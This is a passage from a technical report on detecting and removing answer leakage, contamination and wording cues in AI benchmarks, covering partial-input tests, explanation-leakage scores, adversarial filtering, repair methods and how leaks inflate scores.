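| Context edited to support a different answer (scored by how often the new answer appears) | The test-taker takes the answer from the edited text, whether that text is a leak or fair evidence | The test-taker relies on memory or on unedited text, or the edit made the item confusing |

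The no-context test is the easiest to misread. It removes the context, so a high score is evidence of prior knowledge, contamination or wording cues, not of leakage from the context. To detect leakage from the context, a developer has to keep the suspect text and withhold or change something else. SciPredict's scores with and without background knowledge are a partial-input test of the background alone.

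Suppose a model receives the seedling item with the sentence about the lamps and answers "shorter". The developer removes the sentence, and the model still answers "shorter". It may know what wind does to plants, so this doesn't show whether the sentence would reveal the answer to someone who doesn't know. The developer then restores the sentence but changes "the lower ones" to "the higher ones". If the model now answers "taller", it has followed the sentence about the lamps over whatever it knows about plants.

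Changing fair evidence can also change the model's answer. If the sentence about ethylene were changed to say that the hormone speeds up cell lengthening, a model that reasons from the context should also switch to "taller". An edit can therefore identify the sentence that decides the answer, but the developer still has to judge whether using that sentence bypasses the intended reasoning.

Removing sentences one at a time can also miss a leak. If two sentences each reveal the answer, deleting either one leaves the other in place. It's worth also deleting all the suspect sentences together and comparing the result with guessing.

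### What a model knows before it reads

*LastingBench* uses three checks to find questions that a model answers from memory instead of from the supplied documents. Write L for the model's answer, q for the question, C for the context and a for the gold answer. The method flags an item if any of these holds:

- L(q) = a, so the model is right without the context;
- L(q′, C) ≠ a, where q′ is a rewording of the question with the same meaning;
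- L(q″, C) = a, where q″ contradicts the original question and should have a different answer.

Without context, GPT-4o gave exactly the gold answer to 41% of questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The figure was 27% on MuSiQue, a similar benchmark whose questions depend more tightly on their documents. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may well answer more of the questions without context.

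The other two checks are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory HotpotQA questions, compared with 13% for DeepSeek-V3. Memory could cause this, but so could careless reading, because the old answer is often a prominent name in the documents. On reworded questions from the benchmark 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, which the researchers attribute to memory. But only three of the nine models they tested on this benchmark did worse after rewording, while four did better and two stayed the same. Rewording shouldn't make a memorised question easier, so at least some of these changes must have another cause.

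One failed check is enough to flag an item, so the method flags a large share of both datasets when run with DeepSeek-R1 (61% of MuSiQue and 81% of 2WikiMQA). The published procedure also doesn't require the model to have answered the original wording correctly, so a question that is too hard for DeepSeek-R1 would fail the rewording check and count as leaked. The 61% is therefore not the share of MuSiQue that models have memorised.

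The researchers then had a language model rewrite the passages in the flagged items that supported the gold answer so that they supported a different one, changing "Dubai" to "Mars" in one example. GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45%, or to 49% when the alternative answer was chosen at random. A model that relies on memory would lose points on this test, but so would one that detected an absurd claim or used an unedited passage that still supported the old answer. Counting how often a model gives the old answer rather than a third answer would help separate memory from confusion.

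*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* also measures prior knowledge, in tests of systems that retrieve documents before answering. It defines two quantities:

leakage error = accuracy without context

answerability accuracy = accuracy with the correct documents − accuracy without context

"Leakage error" is a single measure of what this report calls prior knowledge, contamination and wording cues. To reduce it, the researchers built SeedRG, a program that replaces the names in an existing question and its documents with invented names of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony. SeedRG then gives a model the new question three times without the documents, and rejects the question if any response contains the answer.

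The table gives percent accuracy on the original questions and on SeedRG's versions.

| Model and benchmark | No context: original | No context: SeedRG | Correct documents: original | Correct documents: SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 50.0 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5, WikiHop | 62.9 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 45.9 | 13.5 | 93.2 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, WikiHop | 38.6 | 12.9 | 92.9 | 78.6 |

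The invented names clearly make it harder to answer from memory, but the paper's abstract slightly overstates the effect. It gives a reduction of at least 78%, while Claude's no-context accuracy fell by 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. The samples are also small, at 74 and 70 questions.

Accuracy with the correct documents fell too, but answerability doesn't show this because it measures only the difference between accuracy with and without the documents. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, answerability rose from 33.8 to 41.8 points, although the model answered only 43% of the new questions correctly with the right documents. Part of the fall occurred because GPT-5 could no longer rely on memory. But the documents also helped with a smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer without them, down from about two-thirds of those in the original set (33.8 of 50 points) to about 42% in the new one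 (41.8 of 98.6). Some of the new questions are probably harder to read or no longer make sense, unless partial knowledge of the real names had been helping GPT-5 use the original documents. Developers should report both accuracies, not only the difference.

### Answering from the options alone

In an options-only test, the model has to pick an answer from the options without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. Llama 2 reached 58.5% accuracy on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct options and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the answer away.

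A model can answer correctly without seeing the question in at least three ways. It may use the kind of wording cue that test-wise students use, recall an item it has memorised, or infer the missing question. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, argue that contamination is the main reason models score above chance when they see only the options. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks and found options-only scores well above chance on all of them. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models weren't just favouring a position such as C. Replacing the three wrong options with wrong options from other items lowered accuracy substantially. Qwen2-72B's options-only accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, so more than half of its advantage over chance depended on the original combination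 of options.

They then contaminated models on purpose, training them on increasing numbers of test items and measuring options-only accuracy after each increase. The correlation between the number of items and accuracy was above 0.9 on all three benchmarks. To rule out general shortcuts as the cause, they trained Llama 2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects and tested it on those and on 15 others. Its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others.

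This is good evidence that contamination can produce high options-only accuracy, but weaker evidence that it did so in the released models, whose training data nobody outside the companies can inspect. The rise of almost 9 points on the untouched subjects also suggests that the model learned something general, even if memorising accounted for most of the gain. Reasoning would explain the result of the replacement experiment just as well, because the original wrong options help a model work out the missing question, and replacing them removes that help.

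Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested models for memorisation and found little. They gave each model the question with four identical or blank options and asked for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, and only barely. A model could still have memorised the wording of the correct option without its letter, so the test rules out only one form of contamination.

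They also asked Llama 2 to write the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases from ARC, a set of school science questions, in which the model had written an answerable question and picked the gold answer. The invented question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases, but none of the 43 matched it word for word.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, some of which write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. The researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three models and found that the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns and guessed the missing question. When models guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they picked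 the right option and 9% of the time if they picked a wrong one.

A written trace may not describe how a model reached its answer, and a model that had memorised an item could also guess its question well. But if the guessing is genuine, it affects how a developer should treat a high options-only score. Inferring the question doesn't help a model in the ordinary test, where it already has the question and still needs to know the answer, whereas a superficial cue helps a model that doesn't know the answer.

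One of their examples asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. The researchers fixed this flaw in the item by replacing the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose the bottle.

A developer can separate memorisation from the other explanations by running the options-only test on items written after the model's training. If accuracy stays high on those items, memorisation can't be the reason.

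Cao and colleagues also turned the options-only test into a contamination detector, which is less convincing than their training experiments. The detector shuffles each item's options four times and flags the item if the model picks the gold answer at least twice. They trained a model on 5,000 HellaSwag items, mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items it hadn't trained on, and reported a precision of 76% and a recall of 85%. Those figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 26% of the MMLU items, which is the rate expected from random guessing among four options. The comparison is also flawed because HellaSwag is easier than MMLU to answer from the options even without contamination. A fairer trial would have used items the model had and hadn't trained on from the same benchmark.

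### Leakage as a quantity of information

Accuracy records only whether the final answer is right. A context might double a model's confidence in an answer it would have chosen anyway, and the accuracy wouldn't change. Researchers can measure that difference if they have access to the probability p that the model assigns to the gold answer:

gain = log p(answer | question, context) − log p(answer | question)

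If a model gives "shorter" a probability of 0.4 from the question alone and 0.8 with the context added, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. Each doubling of the probability adds one bit, and a context that lowers the probability has a negative gain.

The gain is limited by what the model already knows. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 without the context, a context that makes it certain adds 1.32 bits, but if the probability is already 0.9, even a context that states the answer outright can add only 0.15 bits. A small gain therefore doesn't show that a context is free of leaks, and developers should run this test with a model that doesn't know the subject well.

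A large gain doesn't prove that a context leaks the answer either. The lamps and the sentence about ethylene might each raise the probability of "shorter" from 0.4 to 0.8. The formula would give both of them 1 bit, because it measures only how much a context helps, not how it helps.

### Explanations that give away the label

The same difficulty arose earlier in research on written explanations. Several datasets pair each question with an explanation of its answer, and researchers wanted to score the explanations automatically. The obvious method, checking whether an explanation helps a model predict the answer, or *label*, fails for explanations like "The answer is true", which help the model a lot without explaining anything. Three scores from this research try to separate support from leakage in different ways.

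**Leakage-adjusted simulatability.** Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a small language model, the *simulator*, to predict the label. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the label right from the explanation alone, without the question. This is the context-without-question test from the table above. For each explanation, the researchers then took the simulator's correctness with the question and explanation, and subtracted its correctness with the question alone. They averaged these differences separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

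LAS = ½ (average difference for leaking explanations + average difference for the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 17 points, but the LAS score is (20 − 10)/2 = 5, because it weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, regardless of their size.

By the simulator's test, human-written explanations leaked the label about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Hase and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion clear.

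Three of the researchers also did the simulator's task on 600 explanations, which gives a rare measurement of how well a context-without-question test works. They could predict the label from the explanation alone in 428 cases. The simulator flagged 386 explanations as leaking, and 341 of these were among the 428, so its precision was 88% and its recall was 80%. The precision is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every explanation would have given 71%. The researchers found more leaks than the simulator did, and a stronger model might narrow that difference.

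**REV.** Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty restatement of the question and answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is a refrigerator, the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is an information gain over that sentence:

REV = log p(label | explanation, restatement) − log p(label | restatement)

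An explanation that only repeats the answer should get a REV score of about zero, because the restatement it is compared with already contains the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, while LAS swapped two of them.

The weakness is in the baseline. If the restatement completely reveals the label, the model already predicts it with full confidence, so even a good explanation can't improve the prediction.

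**RORA.** Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, go back to the gain over the question alone, but try to stop the scoring model from using leaks:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are the suspected leaks, since such a model can't do much reasoning.
2. A language model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, so that some copies of an explanation now point to the wrong one.
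3. The scoring model trains on all the copies, with the correct label attached to each. It has to learn to ignore the rewritten words, because they no longer predict the label.

The researchers tested the scores on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The useful facts for that question are that he is a person and that people can ride horses.

| Explanation | Plain gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
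|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Useful facts and the answer | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. Plain gain scores the bare answer far above the useful facts. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because one of its two groups is empty. REV does well on the restatement, as it was designed to, but ranks the useful facts last. Only RORA ranks both sets of useful facts at the top and hardly changes when the answer is added to them.

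In a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions, useful explanations had a RORA score of 1.30, compared with 0.025 for the bare answer. A large gain can therefore come almost entirely from legitimate support, if the leaks' contribution is removed first.

RORA's main limitation for benchmark contexts is that its simple model looks for words that predict the label across a whole dataset, such as "true". It would learn nothing from a sentence about lamps that gives away one item and appears in no other. RORA also needs enough examples to train on, and many expert-written benchmarks have only a few hundred items. None of the three scores accounts for what an item is meant to test, so none could be used to decide whether the sentence about ethylene is a leak.

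### Training on the test set

A developer can look for patterns that recur across a dataset by training a model on the test itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend doing this before release. They worked on benchmarks of questions about images and videos and withheld the visuals, so any success had to come from the text.

The method uses *cross-validation*. The developer divides the items into five groups, trains a model on four of them with the answers included, and tests it on the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different test group, every item has a score from a model that never trained on it. If the model scores much higher than it did before training, the items share a pattern that reveals their answers.

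The researchers trained Qwen2-7B this way. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which make some answers far more common than others. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is books, the books are the correct answer in 60 of 64 cases. Each item looks sound to a reviewer, who can see the pattern only by looking at many items together.

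An ordinary test without the picture would have missed much of this. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, almost the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, yet training on the test's text barely helped Qwen. GPT-4o's success there probably comes from general knowledge, not from a pattern in the test.

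These patterns can affect real scores because a model may train on similar material without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

A simpler version of the method uses a *random forest*, a program that combines many small decision trees. It learns from features that the developer chooses, such as the type of object in the question, and trains in seconds on an ordinary computer. Developers can also see which features it relies on. For questions about the size of an object, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, are nearly all the same size, so a model can estimate the size of one without the video.

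The detector itself can leak if a feature includes the answer to the item under test. To catch this, the researchers suggest scrambling the answers in the held-out group and checking that none of the features change. Related items can cause a similar error. When the researchers kept all the questions about one scene in the same group, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, because some of its earlier score had come from training on other questions about the same scene.

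The method should transfer to text benchmarks with little change. A developer could withhold the context and train a model on any wording cue that a program can count, such as option length. Items from the same source paper belong in the same group.

A low score is only weak evidence that the items don't leak. A stronger model might pick up a pattern that the first one missed, and a test that withholds the context can't detect a leak inside it. Small effects are also hard to detect on small benchmarks. With 200 four-option items, chance alone moves the score by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a shortcut that raises accuracy from 25% to 28% couldn't be distinguished from luck.

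## Removing leakage without spoiling the item

Dropping an item is certain to remove a confirmed leak, but good items take a lot of expert time to produce. SciPredict's took about 18 hours each, so a developer has good reason to attempt a repair, even though repairs can damage the item. The table shows six remedies applied to the seedling item. The fifth row starts from the version with the overly detailed option, and the others start from the version with the lamps.

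| Remedy | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | The benchmark has one fewer question about plants | If plant questions leak more often than others, too few will remain |
| Delete the sentence | The context no longer mentions the lamps | A deleted sentence may contain evidence the test-taker needs |
| Mask the revealing word | "the lamps over the fan-blown group were the ____ ones" | The lamps clearly ended up at different heights, which rules out "about the same height" |
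| Rewrite the context | "The lamps gave both groups the same amount of light" | A rewriter who knows the answer may add a new hint |
| Replace the options | "shorter, though the difference varied from plant to plant" becomes "shorter" | The new options may contain a new cue |
| Change the answer format | The test-taker writes an answer instead of choosing one | The lamps still reveal the answer, and marking is harder |

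### Deleting and masking

Deletion works best when the leak is a separate phrase. In *VeriDx* (2026), a language model checks whether the first description of a patient directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and the researchers delete the phrase if it does. That check would leave "Started on levothyroxine" in place, because it only implies the diagnosis. It is just as easy to delete too much. A question about interpreting a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone level can't be answered if that level is removed.

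*OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark built from meetings in which specialists discuss cancer patients, has unusually detailed rules for deletion. The researchers remove any treatment that the meeting led to, such as "finasteride was initiated", but keep treatments that began earlier and formed part of the patient's history. They then check that every remaining reference and date still refers to the right thing. They also compare the three input fields of each case, because a fact deleted from one may remain in another. They keep a question only if specialists could still reason to the reference answer from the edited record.

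Masking replaces the answer with a visible gap. *MMRareBench* (2026), a rare-disease benchmark, does this for some of its tasks by replacing the diagnosis and its listed synonyms with a marker. The rest of the sentence remains and may still hint at the answer. For example, "The patient's sister also has ____" suggests an inherited disease, and "a blood test confirmed ____" rules out diseases that no blood test can confirm.

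A developer who assembles contexts automatically can avoid the gap by leaving out a field only when it answers the question. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of reading sensor data from industrial robots, most questions come with a description of the robot. The benchmark omits this description when the question asks which robot produced the data. It also explains the phases of a robot's task without giving their times, since some questions ask when a phase begins.

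### Rewriting the text or the options

Rewriting can keep every item in a dataset. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to rewrite a training set of medical cases, some of which had included the final diagnosis or the result of a confirming test. All 13,092 cases kept their original diagnoses, so the set did not become skewed towards diseases that are easy to describe without naming. However, the number of cases kept does not measure how many still leak the answer.

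Rewriting instructions also need to specify what to keep. Sharif and colleagues told their model to keep broad questions, such as one asking what blood abnormalities the doctors found, even when a specific abnormality was a gold answer. Removing every related term would have made the questions too vague to be useful.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes repairs to a set of about 149,000 multiple-choice questions on tissue images. A rule flagged question texts that seemed to state the finding, and Qwen3-32B rewrote 12,534 of them (about 8% of the set). The model could edit only the question text, so it could not accidentally change the options or the gold answer.

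The same model also shortened the options in 25,496 questions (17%) because the correct option was the longest. This repair may have created the opposite cue. If a developer equalises the lengths in exactly those questions, any option that still stands out as the longest is wrong, and a test-taker who notices this can discard it and guess among the other three. It would be safer to equalise the lengths in every question, or to repair only enough questions that the longest option is correct as often as chance predicts. Here it may have been correct less often than that even before the repair.

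New faults are common after rewriting, as Balepur and colleagues found when more than half of their rewritten items had a new error.

### Changing the answer format

Asking for a written answer removes every cue in the options. The conversion can take little work. Only 16 of the 1,365 questions in *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, needed rewording. Marking takes more work, because someone has to decide, for example, whether "stunted" counts as "shorter".

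In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) keep multiple choice but make elimination harder. Their method, *answer pooling*, combines the options from several questions about the same context into one list, and the model must match each question to an option. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million.

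On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, pooling lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points for the strongest of 11 models and by 24 points for the two that lost most. A control experiment kept the longer list but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups. Every model then scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the plausible wrong options, not the length of the list, must have caused the drop.

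One risk of pooling is that an option written for one question may also be a correct answer to another. Eltahir and colleagues used three models to check for such options. Pooling would also do little for the seedling item if the other questions were about leaf colour, because nobody would choose "yellow" as a height. Changing the format cannot fix a leak in the context.

### Discarding what a simple model can solve

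A developer can also use *adversarial filtering*, which means running a simple model on all the items and discarding the ones it solves, instead of repairing items one at a time. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, AFLite.

Crowdworkers wrote WinoGrande's questions in pairs, and each question asks which of two things a sentence refers to. In one pair, a monkey plays with balls and ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can solve both by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey likes. Many pairs shared this pattern, which is hard to see in any single question. AFLite looks for such patterns as follows:

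1. Train RoBERTa, a small language model, on 6,000 of the 53,000 questions, then set those 6,000 aside.
2. Use it to convert each remaining question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, to predict the answers from the embeddings. Test it on the rest. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
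4. Give each question a score, the share of its test predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, counting only scores of at least 75%.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

AFLite reduced the set from about 47,000 questions to 12,282. It sometimes removed only one question of a pair, so about a third of the remaining questions were no longer paired.

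The main objection to AFLite is that it also discards questions that are merely easy. Its classifier uses a capable model's representation of the whole question, so it can predict the right answer even when nothing leaks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model already has them. For example, AFLite might discard the clean seedling item if RoBERTa had learned what wind does to plants.

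Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, had already offered evidence that AFLite finds real shortcuts. When they planted false clues in artificial data, AFLite removed many of the affected examples. They also filtered SNLI, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When RoBERTa was given only the second sentence, its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5% after filtering, a large reduction in leakage but still well above the third expected from guessing.

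But they conceded that the filter might also remove genuinely easy examples. If it had removed only shortcuts that people don't need, human accuracy on SNLI probably wouldn't have fallen from 88.1% to 77.8%.

One reply is that these easy questions should be removed. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between a feature and the answer is spurious. On this view, a test of understanding should not contain questions that a single word gives away, even if the word is relevant. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that this cannot work in practice, because removing too few correlations leaves shortcuts and removing too many discards meaningful information.

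Later experiments supported the critics on using AFLite for test sets. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 models in turn. The models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering, and human annotators disagreed about a disproportionate number of the surviving items. Some of the instability in the rankings was probably noise. On one test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it, and small differences can easily reorder scores that close together.

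Brown and colleagues kept AFLite's loop but hid the part of each item that the test-taker is supposed to need, which here is the video. This answers much of the objection, because a question a model can solve without the video is a poor test of whether it uses the video. They judged each filter by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. For a model trained on similar questions, removing 54% of VSI-Bench at random left the gap at about 12 points. Their automatic filter widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, and their handwritten filters for each question type widened it to 16.7. The gap barely changed for models that had already scored poorly without the video.

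Like RORA, both methods need a pattern that many items share, so neither suits a small benchmark written by experts. AFLite's settings for WinoGrande required 10,000 questions to train each classifier. On larger sets, a high score is better used as a reason to inspect an item than to discard it. Brown and colleagues let the benchmark's designer decide whether to discard an item.

### An order for the checks

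Published pipelines use most of the steps below, but the complete sequence is a synthesis. It puts cheap checks before expensive ones.

1. Define what the test-taker may know. For the seedling item, this could be anything the researchers knew before the trial. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) uses a narrower rule, under which a case history leaks only if it names a diagnosis or a standard synonym. Symptoms that merely suggest the diagnosis may stay.
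2. Match text, searching each item for its gold answer.
3. Have a leakage judge read the items, including those that text matching passed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using both methods to decide which questions to drop.
4. Run partial-input tests. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) combines a test in which a model sees only the question with a human check for copied words and revealing numbers.
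5. Repair the item or drop it. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewers dropped a faulty item only if votes to remove it outnumbered votes to revise it.
6. Repeat every check on the repaired item, including the ones it passed before.
7. Ask someone who hasn't seen the gold answer to solve the item and explain how.
8. Freeze the version, then score the models.

The fourth step can discard sound items if the developer acts on it automatically. Eltahir and colleagues removed QuALITY questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. Three models guessing independently among four options would meet that condition on about 16% of questions.

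The sixth step, repeating all the checks, has the least precedent. Mozafari and colleagues reran their leakage filter after finding new correct answers. Brown and colleagues recommend retesting a filtered benchmark but did not retest their own. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* illustrates why instructions to the rewriter aren't enough. When a language model was instructed to write new questions that depended on the documents, other models could still answer 18% to 53% of them without the documents. With a check that rejected and regenerated failed questions, the range was 1% to 17%.

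The seventh step catches items that a repair has made unanswerable. For FactoryBench, a second solver answered 20 items without seeing the stored answers and matched 19 of them. In *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, experts matched the gold answer on 954 of 1,000 sampled items. Leaking items are also easy to solve, so high agreement is weak evidence that items are sound unless they have already passed the leak checks.

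Freezing the version before scoring prevents a developer from choosing, even unconsciously, removals that favour one model. The BioEVAL team audited questions that nearly all or almost none of its 21 models had answered correctly, then withheld 21 of the 380 questions from scoring. This is a sensible way to find faulty items, but a set corrected with the help of the models' answers is best treated as a new version. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), for example, analyses its original 1,500 questions separately from an audited replication.

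### Reporting removals

Mozafari and colleagues published totals from which we can calculate how many questions they lost to leakage. They started with 17,645 questions, and the first filter removed 2.5%, leaving 17,203. They selected 8,095 of these for the dataset, and the second pass of the filter removed 8.6%, leaving 7,401. The second share was probably larger because the filter also had newly accepted answers to match. The rate of 0.00 reported for the finished passages covers stated leakage only.

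Brown and colleagues' hand-written filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. A model trained on similar questions still scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, so shortcuts remained. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The researchers released the filtered set as a separate benchmark for this reason.

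Other accounts do not give a separate count of items removed for leakage. Automated checks for MMRareBench removed about 30% of candidate items, but that figure also includes items with formatting errors and damaged images. *MRI-Eval* reports only that "a small number" of items were removed for reasons such as duplication, and leaves the details to the project's files.

A dataset's documentation should define leakage, name the models and people who applied the definition, and count leaks separately from other faults. It should also estimate residual leakage from a random sample, as Ma and colleagues did for OracleProto's search results. The OpenTumorBoard researchers audit three groups separately: edited items, untouched items that looked suspicious, and untouched items drawn at random. Only the random group can show how common leaks are among items nobody suspected.

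The following record is for a constructed benchmark of 200 items.

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Items before checking | 200 |
| Flagged by at least one check | 25 |
| Flagged but cleared on review | 10 |
| Flagged and repaired | 11 |
| Flagged and dropped | 4, of which 3 were about plants |
| Unflagged items read at random | 100 of 175 |
| Leaks found in that sample | 3, all repaired |
| Items in the frozen version | 196 |
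| Estimated leaks among the 75 unread items | About 2, but possibly 6 |

The developer should also keep the original text of the 14 repaired items. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that a filtered set may differ from the full one in content and difficulty, so a score difference between them can have several causes. Scoring the same models on both versions of these items holds the subject matter constant, although a repair can still change an item's difficulty in ways unrelated to the leak.

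## How leakage changes the scores of models and human experts

Two leaks among 196 items can raise a score by about 1 percentage point at most. An unchecked benchmark may contain many more leaks, and they may help models and experts by different amounts.

If λ is the share of items that leak, the score is a weighted average:

observed accuracy = (1 − λ) × clean accuracy + λ × accuracy on leaking items

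Suppose a model and a group of experts are equally good at the task, each getting 20% of the clean items right. One item in ten leaks its answer. The model gets 90% of the leaking items right, and the experts get 50%.

| Test-taker | From clean items | From leaking items | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 27% |
| Experts | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 23% |

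The model appears to be 4 points better than the experts. SciPredict's best model beat its experts by 5 points without background knowledge, though there is no evidence that leaks caused that gap. The model's 90% is realistic when the context states the answer, since the search agent in the medical tests answered 74% to 100% of questions correctly after finding a leaked answer. The experts' 50% is only an assumption.

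Subtracting clean accuracy from both sides gives the inflation:

inflation = λ × (accuracy on leaking items − clean accuracy)

This assumes that the leaking items would have been as hard as the others without the leak. The inflation is smaller for strong test-takers, who would have got many of those items right anyway. If two models would score 60% and 40% without leaks, and both get 90% of the leaking items right, they score 63% and 45% when 10% of the items leak. The leaks narrow the gap from 20 points to 18 without changing the order.

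Leakage changes the order of two test-takers only if the weaker one uses the leaks better. If λ is 10% and the weaker test-taker scores 40 points higher on leaking items, it can overtake one whose clean accuracy is up to 4.4 points higher. The same reasoning applies to contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found inflation that differed between models, which can distort a ranking, in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations.

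### Students taking flawed exams

The best evidence on how much wording cues help people comes from a mock exam for medical students. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, wrote pairs of five-option questions with the same content, one sound and one deliberately flawed. They tested ten kinds of flaw, most of them with ten pairs. One group of students took flawed questions in the first half and sound ones in the second, and another group did the opposite. Nobody saw both versions of a question. The table gives the average percentage correct for six of the flaws.

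| Fault | Sound version | Flawed version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longest option is correct | 61.9 | 66.2 | +4.4 |
| A term named after a person hints at the answer | 63.0 | 71.3 | +8.3 |
| Some wrong options are implausible | 47.0 | 51.5 | +4.5 |
| Two options form a pair that includes the answer | 54.0 | 50.4 | −3.6 |
| The question is phrased negatively | 50.3 | 60.7 | +10.4 |
| The main idea is in the options, not the question | 64.0 | 50.8 | −13.1 |

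Pham and colleagues had expected negative phrasing to lower scores. They suggest that writers may make the one false statement too obviously false, which would hint at the answer. The drop in scores for paired options could be due to chance.

Even the clearest cue, the term named after a person, would raise an average score by only 0.8 points if a tenth of the items contained it. Stated answers could raise it much more. The gains for long options and implausible ones are uncertain, because neither would be statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons. With only ten questions per fault, the results may not apply to other questions with the same fault.

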